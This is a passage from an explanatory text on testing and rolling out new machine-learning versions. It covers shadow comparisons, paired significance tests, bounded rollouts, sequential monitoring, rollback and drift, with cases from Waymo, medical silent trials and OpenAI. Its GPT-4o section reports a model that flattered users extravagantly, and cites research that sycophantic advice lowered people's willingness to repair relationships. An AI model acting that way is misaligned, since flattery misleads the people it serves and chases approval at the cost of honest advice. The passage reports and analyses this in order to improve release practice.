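The easiest check in shadow is comparing the candidate's outputs with the incumbent's. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* reports that more than 75% of the company's critical online uses of machine learning include shadow testing. Uber's automatic version mainly looks for prediction drift, a change in the overall pattern of outputs, and teams set up any other checks themselves. Many models are retrained every day or week, so an automatic alarm that takes little effort makes sense, and it should catch a model that suddenly gives everyone the same score.

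Comparing the overall pattern of the two versions' outputs doesn't show which version is right, and it may miss large differences. Two refund agents could each pay 60% of claims and still disagree on as many as 80% of them.

Comparing individual decisions is better, but a disagreement may be an improvement by the candidate. *From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing* (2026) describes a company that relies on outside providers and was testing a new policy for choosing among them. It gives three sample records from the shadow stage. In normal conditions, both policies chose the same provider. In two incidents, the incumbent kept sending requests to provider A, which was working badly, while the candidate recommended provider B. A gate that required agreement would have counted both recommendations as faults. However, the requests never went to B, so the records cannot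 show that B would have handled them well.

The two versions can also agree on a wrong answer. The refund company's candidate learned from conversations the incumbent handled, so it may have learned the incumbent's mistakes. If both versions pay refunds on sale items that the rules exclude, comparing them will never reveal the error.

### Reviewing the disagreements

Suppose the two versions choose different actions in 1% of conversations, or 1,000 a day. Reviewers read a random sample of 800 of these. They don't know which version made which decision, and they see the conversation only up to the decision, because a customer's later thanks or anger would reveal what the incumbent did. In 300 cases, both decisions are acceptable or both are wrong. In the other 500, only one is acceptable, the candidate's in 280 and the incumbent's in 220.

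If the versions were equally good, each would be right in about 250 of the 500, with a standard deviation of √500 / 2, or about 11.2. The candidate's 280 is 30 above that, so

z = (280 − 220) / √500 ≈ 2.7.

A gap this large in either direction would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. This calculation, called McNemar's test, ignores the 300 cases in which neither version did better, because they contain no evidence about which is better.

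The candidate was right 60 more times than the current version across 800 disagreements, which corresponds to 75 fewer wrong decisions a day. Allowing for chance, the true figure is probably between 20 and 130.

The calculation assumes that the 500 cases are independent. Suppose the company misprinted a voucher that week, and only the candidate handled the resulting claims correctly. If 60 of the candidate's 280 successes came from that voucher, the two versions are tied at 220 each on the remaining cases. Reviewers should therefore note the apparent cause of each disagreement, and the company should repeat the test with each common cause counted once.

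The test also doesn't show how often the candidate is wrong overall. The gate sheet allows at most 83 wrong refunds in 20,000 conversations, and the versions agree in nearly all conversations. The company must therefore also check a random sample of agreements and weight the two groups by their real shares. If the candidate pays wrongly in 0.20% of agreements, which make up 99% of conversations, and in 20% of disagreements, its overall rate is 0.99 × 0.20% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 0.40%. A review of disagreements alone would miss about half of its wrong refunds.

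Reviewers can also be mistaken, so the company should compare their verdicts with later outcomes. Suppose the incumbent paid a claim that the candidate would have refused. If the parcel turns up three weeks later with the wrong item inside, the candidate was right. But if the incumbent refused a claim that the candidate would have paid, and the customer gave up, the company may never find out whether the claim was genuine. It will therefore know least about claims of this second kind.

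### When a task has several steps

Once the two versions choose different actions, the live inputs that follow are responses to the incumbent's action only. For example, if the incumbent pays a claim and the candidate asks for a receipt, the customer takes the payment and leaves. The customer never sees the candidate's request, so there is no reply from which the candidate can continue.

The new version and the live version often diverge in long tasks, even when they are similar. If they choose the same action 95% of the time at each step, they will choose the same action at all eight steps of a refund in only about 66% of conversations (0.95⁸). With 30 steps, the figure is about 21%.

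One remedy is to test single steps, as in replay, by returning the candidate to the incumbent's path after each one. This gives the company a comparison at every step, but it doesn't show how the candidate handles the results of its own choices. A single habit, such as asking for receipts, can also produce several disagreements in one conversation, so the company should count only the first disagreement in each conversation for the paired test.

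The company can also copy the state of the conversation at the first disagreement and let the candidate finish in the sandbox with a simulated customer. This is a good way to test whether the candidate can complete the cases that real customers bring. The candidate's success rate depends on how well the simulation imitates people, so the company should report it separately from the live comparison.

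### The shadow-risk score

The paired test counts every wrong decision equally, although a wrong refund of $2,000 matters more than one of $20. Bista proposes a measure for network controllers that takes cost into account. In a situation s, the shadow-risk score is

predicted cost of the candidate's action in s − predicted cost of the incumbent's action in s.

A positive score means the candidate's choice looks riskier. Because the costs are predictions, the company gets a score immediately instead of waiting for outcomes.

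Suppose a customer claims $200 and the candidate would pay at once, while the incumbent asks for a receipt. The company's cost model puts the chance that the claim is invalid at 10%, so paying has an expected cost of $20. Asking for a receipt costs $5 in time and annoyance. The score is +$15, which counts against the candidate. But if only 2% of such claims are invalid, paying costs $4 on average and the score should be −$1. In that case the candidate's decision was slightly better, and the cost model ranked the two decisions in the wrong order.

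The result therefore depends on how good the cost model is. Bista requires it to be calibrated, meaning that when it predicts $20, the actual cost should average about $20. The company can check this for the incumbent's actions, because it sees what follows them, but not for the candidate's, because nobody carries them out. The cost model probably learned from the incumbent's records too. If so, its predictions will be weakest for actions the incumbent seldom takes, and a candidate that differs from the incumbent may choose many of those.

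Bista recommends continuing the shadow stage until the score is stable across different conditions, which for a network include changing traffic and broken links. Stability is necessary but not enough, because a candidate could be consistently $15 worse. The company also needs limits on the average score and on the worst single decisions. If 999 decisions save $1 each and one loses $900, the candidate is still about ten cents better per decision on average.

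Even a mediocre cost model can help the company decide which disagreements people should read first. The company should keep those cases out of the paired test, which needs a random sample.

### A simulated robot arm

Qin and colleagues tried to measure what a shadow stage adds to the other checks. Their simulated robot arm had to grasp, align and place objects. For each skill, they prepared six sound upgrades and eight faulty ones. Some of the faulty versions took inputs in a different form or requested wider permissions. Others moved the arm too aggressively or could not recover from a failure.

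The team ran six rounds of upgrades with 15 random seeds, the numbers that determine chance events in a simulation. They compared a robot that never changed, one that adopted every new version immediately, and one that used the full staged process.

| Last round, average of 15 runs | No upgrades | Unchecked upgrades | Staged upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
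| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Episodes that broke or nearly broke a rule | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The reduction in unsafe activations is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). None of the 15 runs ended with an unsafe version in service, but by the formula used for clean replays, the true rate could still be as high as about 18%.

The staged process probably also lowered the robot's task success rate. The 5.5-point difference from unchecked upgrades could be due to chance (p = 0.094), but Qin and colleagues think a modest real reduction is more likely. Unchecked upgrades added 7.4 points to the robot's original success rate, and staged upgrades added 1.9, about a quarter as much. These averages don't support their claim that staging preserved most of the benefit of upgrading.

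A separate experiment with five seeds compared the sandbox with the shadow stage. Of the regressions detected, the sandbox found 60% and the shadow stage found the other 40%. These percentages exclude any regressions that both stages missed. In an average run, the sandbox found 24 cases of behaviour drifting towards the limits of the rules, 18 stalls and 6 failures of recovery. The shadow stage found 17 more cases of drifting behaviour and some further stalls. It also found all 8 cases of retry instability, in which a new version repeats failed attempts too often. The sandbox missed these because they appeared only with the timing of the live task.

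Qin and colleagues also estimated the effect of removing each stage, mostly by recalculating from the records of the full process. Without the shadow stage, unsafe activations rose from zero to 6.2% but task success barely changed, so a team that measured only task success would have seen little benefit from the stage. Without the sandbox, unsafe activations rose to 12.5%.

Another experiment disturbed versions already in service, for example with noisy sensors or slow motors, and tested whether the system could return to the previous version. Rollback succeeded in about 80% of attempts (the paper gives both 79.8% and 79.6%). One failure in five is a lot for a safety measure, especially since the simulation can reset the arm instantly, while a real arm might be holding a glass.

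The "live" setting was also a simulation. Two versions cannot move one arm at once, so the shadow version ran in a parallel simulator. The team wrote the conditions for both stages and planted the faults. Its compatibility checks targeted the same kinds of fault. The 60/40 split therefore depends partly on which conditions the team put in each stage. Qin and colleagues say they did not test the worn joints, irregular communications and people reaching across the table that a real workshop would add. Their result is still good evidence that sandbox testing can miss a fault that appears under different timing.

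### Silent trials in medicine

Some evidence from live settings comes from medicine. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* searched three databases for trials published between 2015 and 2025, and 75 of the 891 records met its criteria. The great majority reported technical measures such as AUC or precision, the share of a model's alarms that are correct. Far fewer reported checking the model's outputs against what was true of the patients in the clinic, and how thoroughly they checked varied greatly. The trials also said relatively little about how staff would use the model. The review found large differences in what papers reported, so some teams may have done more than they published.

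Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, said in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials used measures that weren't clinically useful. No formal guidelines for silent trials exist, but an international group called CANAIRI is developing some. According to its founding commentary, *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), silent trials could also cover data security, the choice of risk thresholds, the fit with hospital routines, and fairness to local groups of patients.

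The Toronto kidney trial did some of this. *The silent trial* reports that a separate research team recorded the model's predictions from August to December 2020. At first the model flagged every kidney as obstructed. As the team suspected, the new patients differed in age and in the balance of left and right kidneys, but giving the model this information raised its AUC only from 0.50 to 0.51. The original images had been JPEGs, while many of the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs and ran the model again, the AUC rose to about 0.85.

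Replaying the old images could not have revealed this, because they were all in the old format. The case also shows why a team should test its explanations. The differences in age and side were real and were plausible explanations, but correcting for them alone would have left the model useless.

The team then retrained the model on the old and new images together and tested it on a fresh group of patients, because the first group's images had become training data. The new AUC was 0.91, but AUC does not measure how many alarms will be false. At the chosen cut-off, the model caught 97% of obstructed kidneys and correctly cleared 54% of the others. The group had 75 scans of obstructed kidneys and 636 of others, so the model would have raised about 73 correct alarms and 293 false ones. Whether four false alarms for each correct one is acceptable depends on what clinicians would do after an alarm,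 which the silent trial did not test.

The trial also took its correct answers from the incumbent, in this case ordinary medical care. The team counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery. Hiding the predictions kept the model from influencing the surgeons, but the trial still measured how well the model predicted their decisions. If they operated on some children unnecessarily, the trial would have counted predictions of those operations as correct.

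A silent trial cannot show whether a model improves patient outcomes, because nobody acts on its predictions. Evidence about outcomes is scarce. According to HealthDay (2026), a study published in August 2026 found that only three of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

### Shadow deployment and drift

Shadow deployment runs the candidate on live inputs, so the candidate is exposed to many changes as soon as they happen. If the refund company adds a payment method on Monday, the candidate gets its first questions about it that day. Comparing the two versions can also reveal that something has changed. Suppose they agreed in 99% of conversations last week and 96% this week. If the company has altered neither version, the cause must be a change in the customers' messages or in the data and tools that the versions use.

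The shadow stage tests the candidate only on inputs that arrive while it runs. A two-week run in October would include no Christmas returns and couldn't show how the candidate would handle a rule that takes effect in November. Copying traffic for longer would cover more of the year, but it would delay the benefits of a better candidate and roughly double the company's computing bill while it lasts.

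Many outcomes also arrive too late to be used in the shadow stage. If customers have 60 days to dispute a decision, a two-week stage will end before most disputes begin. The company must then rely on its reviewers, who may still be applying an old rule.

Customers also can't react to the candidate during a shadow run, because they never see its decisions. If it pays whenever someone mentions a lawyer, customers could learn to mention one after release. The shadow log will contain only the few who happened to do so, and the candidate may look harmless.

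## Giving the new version a bounded share of live use

In a bounded rollout, the candidate replies to real customers and issues real refunds. The refund company can then see whether customers answer a request for a receipt or give up, how many later dispute a decision, and whether any learn that mentioning a lawyer helps. Mistakes now lose the company money and goodwill, so it must also decide how much harm to accept while it learns.

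### Choosing the bound

The most familiar bound is a limit on the candidate's share of traffic. It limits how many customers a fault can reach, but not how much each error can cost. The candidate could still pay out $5,000 in its first conversation, so the company can combine several bounds.

| Bound | Example for the refund agent | Harm it limits | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Only customers who volunteer | Harm to people who did not agree to a trial | Customers less patient than volunteers |
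| Traffic | 1% of customers, chosen at random | The number of people a fault reaches | Effects that need many users |
| Permitted actions | It may pay or ask for a receipt, but staff approve every refusal | Wrongly refused claims | Refusals without supervision |
| Spending | At most $100 a refund and $30,000 a day | Money lost | Large claims |
| Places | One country | Errors about unfamiliar laws and languages | Every other country |
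| Hours | Working hours only | The time before someone notices a fault | Customers who write at night |

Each bound also limits what the company can learn. If the candidate may refund at most $100, the company can't see how it would handle $2,000 claims. It makes sense to put the tightest bounds on actions that nobody can reverse, and to lift one bound at a time so that staff can tell which change exposed a new fault.

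Something outside the candidate has to enforce the bound, because the candidate can misread a limit written in its prompt. If the payment tool rejects refunds above $100, the limit holds even when the candidate makes that mistake.

### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, tightened the limits on where its driverless cars could drive in November 2026. It took them off freeways across the United States but kept them on city streets.

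Waymo had begun running driverless cars on California freeways a year earlier, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Waymo's filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes the first failures. On 11 and 19 April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in six events. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo paused its freeway service, began installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

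The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three cars entered a construction zone on a California freeway on 5 November, and that the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (Infobae, 2026) counts 11 cars that entered closed freeway lanes after 1 October. Three of them did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo changed its operating limits to keep cars away from closures.

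On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all state freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets. City service continued (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026), and Waymo kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November that Waymo had since recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. When Waymo announced the recall, it was still working on the remedy for closed lanes (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

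Restricting where the cars could drive suited this fault because the failures that prompted the ban all happened on freeways. The narrower limit of 6 November presumably depended on knowing where the closures were. A ban on all freeway driving didn't require that knowledge, and a car can tell a freeway from a street far more reliably than it can recognise a half-closed lane.

Deciding when to widen the bound again is harder. The spring failures occurred on three days in a 38-day span, or about one day in 13. By the formula used earlier for clean replays, Waymo would need about 39 days of normal freeway service without a failure to be 95% sure that such days had become any rarer. Showing that they had become ten times rarer would take more than a year. Live driving can't confirm such a repair quickly, so most of the evidence has to come from a sandbox or a test track with many different closures.

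Waymo has also bounded live use by weather. After cars drove onto flooded roads, it tightened its weather limits and changed its maps while engineers worked on a permanent fix, according to NHTSA. All the affected cars had the new limits by 20 April. The limits were not enough, and a month later Waymo suspended all service in four southern cities during extreme weather, as SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) reports.

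### Assigning customers and setting guardrails

Within the bound, developers should choose at random who gets the candidate. If the refund company let staff pick the conversations, they might choose easy ones, and the candidate would look better than it is. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) explains that Netflix randomly assigns a small part of its traffic to either the release candidate or a copy of the previous version. Both groups face the same conditions at the same time, so engineers can attribute a difference between them to the software.

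The company should also assign versions by customer rather than by conversation. Otherwise, a customer whom the incumbent had refused could write again and perhaps reach the candidate. A program can turn each customer's account number into a fixed but effectively random number from 0 to 99. Customers with the number 0 get the candidate at 1%, and those with numbers from 0 to 9 get it at 10%, so customers who already have the candidate keep it as the share grows. Fraudsters with several accounts can still compare the versions.

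The guardrail metrics for this stage include every metric on the gate sheet that applies to live use, such as duplicate payments and reply times. The company should add measures it can collect only once customers see the candidate's answers, such as complaints, disputes and requests for a human.

Averages are a poor choice for some of these. Lindon and colleagues give the example of the delay between pressing play and the start of a film. Two versions can have the same average delay while one makes a few viewers wait far longer, which Netflix's engineers consider a severe fault. Suppose the incumbent always replies in about four seconds, while the candidate replies in three seconds 98% of the time and in 53 seconds otherwise. Both average about four seconds, and the candidate would pass the gate sheet's limit because more than 95% of its replies arrive within ten seconds. Netflix's tests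 compare the whole distribution, so they can catch a fault like this.

### How many conversations the comparison needs

Suppose the incumbent's rate of wrong refunds is p₁ and the candidate's is p₂. The number of conversations needed for each version is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

z₁ sets the rate of false alarms, and is 1.96 for a 5% chance of reporting a difference in either direction when none exists. z₂ sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of the given size, and is 0.84 for 80% power. So the first factor is 2.80², or about 7.85.

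If the candidate raises wrong refunds from 0.50% to 0.60%, the formula gives

n = 7.85 × (0.004975 + 0.005964) / 0.001² ≈ 86,000.

The candidate would need 86 days to reach that number at 1% of traffic, or 1,000 conversations a day, and about nine days at 10%. Larger faults show up much sooner because the formula squares the difference between the rates.

| Candidate's true rate | Conversations per version | Days at 1% | Days at 10% | Extra wrong refunds by then |
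|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60% | 86,000 | 86 | 9 | 86 |
| 0.75% | 16,000 | 16 | 2 | 39 |
| 1.00% | 4,700 | 5 | Half a day | 23 |

A smaller share slows harm and detection equally. At either share, the candidate makes about 86 extra wrong refunds before the company has enough data to detect a rise to 0.60%. At the smaller share, those refunds are spread over three months, and the company has to wait that long to make a decision.

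A small share of traffic is most useful against severe faults. Suppose the candidate starts issuing wrong refunds to 20% of claimants, and staff need a day to notice and stop it. That day it issues 200 wrong refunds at 1% of traffic, 2,000 at 10%, and 20,000 after a full release. A few hundred conversations are enough to reveal the fault, so the harm here depends on how fast staff react.

These figures assume that reviewers check every conversation in both groups, or 2,000 a day at a 1% share. If they check one in ten, detection takes ten times as long. Comparing the candidate with all of the incumbent's conversations, instead of a group of equal size, would cut the candidate's required sample to about 47,000, but reviewers would have to check about 4.7 million of the incumbent's conversations. Conversations from the same customer also tend to resemble one another, so a sample with repeat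 customers is less informative than its size suggests.

### Looking at the results early

The formula assumes that the team checks the result once, at the end of the 86 days, and the 5% false alarm rate applies only to that check. Teams want to look sooner, but early in a rollout the measured difference between two equally good versions fluctuates by chance, and each extra check is another opportunity to find it past the threshold. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%, and with 86 daily checks it is more than one in three.

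*Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015) called ordinary significance tests wholly unreliable when people watch the results continuously and decide as they go. According to Lindon and colleagues, Netflix found its developers doing this with tests designed to be used once, and built tests that allow continuous monitoring.

Such sequential tests require stronger evidence at each look, so the total chance of a false alarm stays below the limit. In one simple test, the company sends equal numbers of conversations to the candidate and the incumbent and keeps a score that starts at 1. Each wrong refund by the candidate multiplies the score by 12/11, and each one by the incumbent multiplies it by 10/11. The multipliers come from the rise the company wants to detect. If the rates are 0.60% and 0.50%, the candidate makes six of every 11 wrong refunds. Dividing 6/11 by one half, the candidate's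 share if the rates were equal, gives 12/11.

If the versions are equally good, the next wrong refund is equally likely to come from either. The score then goes up or down by the same amount with equal probability, so its average stays at 1. It can't reach 20 more than one time in 20, because those cases alone would pull the average above 1. The company can therefore update the score after every wrong refund and stop the rollout if the score ever reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

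At 1% of traffic for each version, this test takes about 66 days on average to detect a true rate of 0.60%. It detects a rate of 1.0% in about eight days and a rate of 5% in less than one. A fixed test planned to detect a rate of 0.60% would have run for 86 days in all three cases. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops more general methods for counts of errors and other events in canary releases. These methods allow the underlying rate of events to change over time, which matters if customers make more mistaken claims in January.

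Simulations and commercial use both support sequential tests. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey with no real effects and checked the results after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while sequential tests kept the false positive rate below 5%. Adobe offers sequential methods in its testing service, and *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) examined them on thousands of real experiments.

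A sequential test still needs a way to end when the candidate is as good as the incumbent, because the score then usually sinks towards zero and the test would run forever. Lindon and colleagues add a rule that ends the test once any remaining difference is too small to matter. A company with many guardrail metrics also needs a stricter limit for each, because false alarms add up across metrics.

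Delayed outcomes further complicate early looks because the candidate can change how long outcomes take to arrive. Suppose its politer explanations of refusals lead customers to wait 40 days before disputing them, instead of ten. After two weeks, the candidate appears to cause fewer disputes. Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, estimate the total outcome each version would have produced by a given date if it had served everyone. Their method allows valid monitoring of the disputes so far but does not predict later ones.

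### Widening the rollout

Teams often treat every step of a rollout alike. When Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) studied LinkedIn's rollouts in *SQR*, the company was running more than 5,000 experiments a year. An average experiment took four steps of about six days each to reach all users, and engineers waited almost as long at 5% of traffic as at 50%. Xu and colleagues recommend using the small early steps only to check for serious damage, then moving quickly to 50%, where the measurement is most precise. They recommend staying there for at least a week to include both weekday and weekend users.

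Their reason is that the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1 / [q(1 − q)], where q is the candidate's share and the incumbent serves everyone else. This expression equals 4 at a share of 50%, about 11 at 10% and about 101 at 1%, so for the same total traffic, the margin of error is about five times as wide at 1% as at 50%.

A long test at a small share can do more harm than a short test at a larger one. Xu and colleagues consider a change that lowers revenue by 1%. A two-week test at 10% exposes the equivalent of 1.4 days of full traffic to the loss and fails to detect it. A two-day test at 50% exposes only one day's worth and detects it. At LinkedIn, waiting longer adds little evidence because many of the same members keep coming back. But most of the refund company's customers write only once, so each extra day brings new evidence.

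Moving quickly to 50% also suits a website better than an agent that spends money. The refund company could do its main measurement at 10%, where nine days are enough to detect a rise of 0.10 points.

The company can choose the size of each step from the evidence so far. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) proposes taking the largest next step that keeps the probability of losing more than a fixed amount below a chosen limit. Suppose the company will accept at most a 5% chance of more than 100 extra wrong refunds in the coming week. After ten days at 1% of traffic, each version has handled 10,000 conversations and made 50 wrong refunds. The measured difference in their error rates is zero, with a standard error of 0.10 percentage points, so there is about a 5% chance that the candidate's rate is more than 0.164 points worse. The company can therefore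 give the candidate about 61,000 conversations next week (100 divided by 0.00164), or roughly 9% of the week's traffic.

The company must compare the versions within each step before combining the results. Suppose both versions have a wrong-refund rate of 0.4% in the last week of December and 0.8% in the first week of January. If the company raises the candidate's share from 1% to 10% between those weeks, most of the candidate's conversations fall in the January week. Pooling both weeks then makes the candidate look worse, with a rate of 0.76% compared with 0.59% for the incumbent.

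### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

The sycophantic GPT-4o passed its A/B test because users liked it, and more data would not have changed that.

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, which score replies for qualities such as correctness and safety. It believes that adding users' ratings, together with changes to memory and fresher data, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

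*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, that engineers made many versions of ChatGPT and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. When OpenAI gave these to some of its users, they preferred the replies from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back every day.

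The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised doubts about HH, finding that it flattered people extravagantly and was too eager to keep conversations going. Staff set up a channel to discuss the problem, but managers gave more weight to the positive results. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout took two days, ending on Friday 25 April, and users complained immediately. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the flattery. The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. Free users got the old model back before paying users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

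The users' preference for HH was real, so a larger A/B test would only have let OpenAI measure it more precisely. If 55% of 10,000 comparisons favour a flattering model, the margin of error is about one percentage point. With a million comparisons, it is about a tenth of a point.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues found the same conflict in controlled experiments (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025). In one of them, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Preference and return visits, the measures on which HH had won, can therefore improve as the advice gets worse.

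OpenAI needed a different measure, such as how often the model endorses a plan that independent judges consider bad. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The public complaints contained information the A/B test had not collected, so reading what test users wrote about the model might have helped more than adding more users to the test.

OpenAI afterwards changed its rules so that problems with honesty, reliability or personality can block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates with their known limitations.

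### Harms that a small share hides

Some effects appear only after a rollout has ended. Xu and colleagues note that users' first reactions to a major redesign, good or bad, often fade. Other effects build up. OpenAI admitted focusing on short-term feedback without fully accounting for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A customer who gets an unhelpful answer from the refund agent may say nothing and shop elsewhere next year.

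A limited rollout can also miss harm to small groups of users. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A random test group of 10,000 would include about seven such users, and the average satisfaction score would hardly change even if the new version harmed all of them.

Rare situations are just as hard to test. Waymo told SFist in May that its cars safely passed construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. If one passage in 36,000 went wrong, a trial with 1% of that driving would cover 100 zones a day and run for about a year, on average, before the first failure. Repairs to rare faults are equally slow to verify. In December 2025 Waymo reported that some cars had stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's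 *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had already updated the software, but The Straits Times reports that NHTSA is now investigating whether the update worked, because most of the known violations came after it.

Other effects appear only at scale. When a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes requested confirmation before crossing. This had worked in smaller outages. This time, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and waiting cars added to the congestion, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis also blocked one another, a problem that is hard to solve if the operator treats each car as independent.

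The refund company could overload its staff in the same way. If the candidate passes 3% of its conversations to human colleagues, they receive 30 a day at 1% of traffic, and nobody notices. After a full release they would receive 3,000 a day, and if they can handle only 1,000, customers will wait for weeks. The company can find this problem early by reducing the staff in proportion to the traffic. With 1% of the usual staff time, the team could handle ten cases a day, and the queue would grow from the first day.

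### The limits of rollback

The gate sheet requires staff to restore the incumbent within 15 minutes in a drill. The drill should include conversations in progress, because the incumbent may take over a conversation in which the candidate has just promised the customer $80. It should also take place under full load, because the company can't send all the traffic back at once if it has shut down most of the incumbent's servers by the time the candidate reaches 50% of traffic.

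Even a fast rollback doesn't undo the candidate's past actions. The company can make some of them reversible by holding the candidate's refunds for 24 hours before the bank sends them. If staff discover a severe fault after eight hours, they can cancel every payment it caused. The delay doesn't help with a rise from 0.50% to 0.60%, which takes weeks to detect, and it makes honest customers wait. Customers who have learned that mentioning a lawyer works on the candidate will also try it on the incumbent after a rollback.

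The version a team rolls back to may have faults of its own. OpenAI replaced HH with GG, the version from March, which was also too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A team that compares each candidate only with the incumbent can keep a fault that both share, then roll back to a version with that fault in an emergency.

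The old version may also be out of date. Suppose the company cuts its return period from 60 days to 30 during the rollout and updates the rule only in the new version. A rollback would bring back an agent that pays claims made after the new deadline. As long as the company might need to roll back, it therefore has to keep the old version's rules and tools current and retest that version after each change.

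### When both versions get worse

Environment drift affects the candidate and the incumbent together. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair, because both serve similar customers in the same week, but both can get worse while the difference between them stays the same. Suppose the incumbent makes wrong refunds in 0.50% of conversations in October and the candidate in 0.40%. In November a new type of fraud raises both rates by 0.40 points, to 0.90% and 0.80%. The candidate is still better by 0.10 points, so it passes any gate that depends only on the comparison. But after a full release it would make 800 wrong refunds a day, compared with the incumbent's 500 when the project started.

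The company therefore also needs an absolute limit. On the gate sheet this is 83 wrong refunds in 20,000 checked conversations, and reviewers can apply it to each week of the rollout. In November the candidate would make about 160 and fail, even though the incumbent would do worse. The company should probably keep the candidate at its current share and deal with the fraud.

A fair comparison in November does not settle which version will be better in January. Lindon and Kallus argue that when conditions change, monitoring can establish only what has happened so far, and that declaring a permanent winner requires strong assumptions about the future. The comparison ends after a full release unless the company keeps a holdback group on the old version.

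## Detecting changes in the environment after validation

A version that passed every gate in October was tested under October's conditions, but the refund company will use it through the winter, when its customers, rules and software may all be different.

### A pass is evidence about a period

If important changes arrive at random, once every 90 days on average, the chance of at least one in t days is 1 − e^(−t/90). This is about 7% for a seven-day shadow run and about 86% for the next 180 days of service. The shadow run would have to last 62 days to have an even chance of including at least one change. Even then, a version that handled a new payment method might fail when the next change was a new kind of fraud.

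The company can prepare for changes whose dates it knows, such as a new consumer law, by adding them to the sandbox. For other changes, it has to keep measuring the model's behaviour after release. OpenAI found that rates of misbehaviour can vary while the model stays the same, so one good week is weak evidence even when the environment is stable.

### Why a side-by-side comparison hides shared drift

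As in the rollout example, a fraud that raises both versions' error rates equally leaves the gap between them unchanged. To see why, let a be the old version's rate of wrong refunds and b the new version's. The comparison measures b − a. If a change in the environment adds d to both rates, the comparison gives

(b + d) − (a + d) = b − a,

so d disappears. Suppose the old version's rate is 0.50% and the new version's is 0.45%, and a new fraud adds one percentage point to each. The rates become 1.50% and 1.45%, and the new version still looks better by 0.05 points.

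If the change affects the versions differently, the gap moves by the difference between the two effects, so the comparison reveals only the part of the drift that the versions do not share. The new version can even appear to improve while its service gets much worse. For example, a fraud that tripled both rates would raise them to 1.50% and 1.35%, and the new version's lead would grow from 0.05 to 0.15 percentage points.

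Sadeghian and colleagues therefore add an absolute test to their canary: a new model must beat a program that always gives the most common answer. This test catches a broken model but is easy to pass. If 90% of claims are valid, a program that approves everything is right 90% of the time, so the refund company's agent would still pass with ten times its usual error rate. The company needs an error limit much closer to the agent's normal rate, such as 0.60%.

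### Four ways to keep measuring

| Method | What it adds | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute monitoring: reviewers check a random sample of live decisions against a fixed limit | A rise in errors, even if every version shares it | The cause, and whether another version would do better |
| Holdback group: 1% of customers stay on the old version after release | Whether the new version's advantage lasts once customers have got used to it | Shared drift and small differences |
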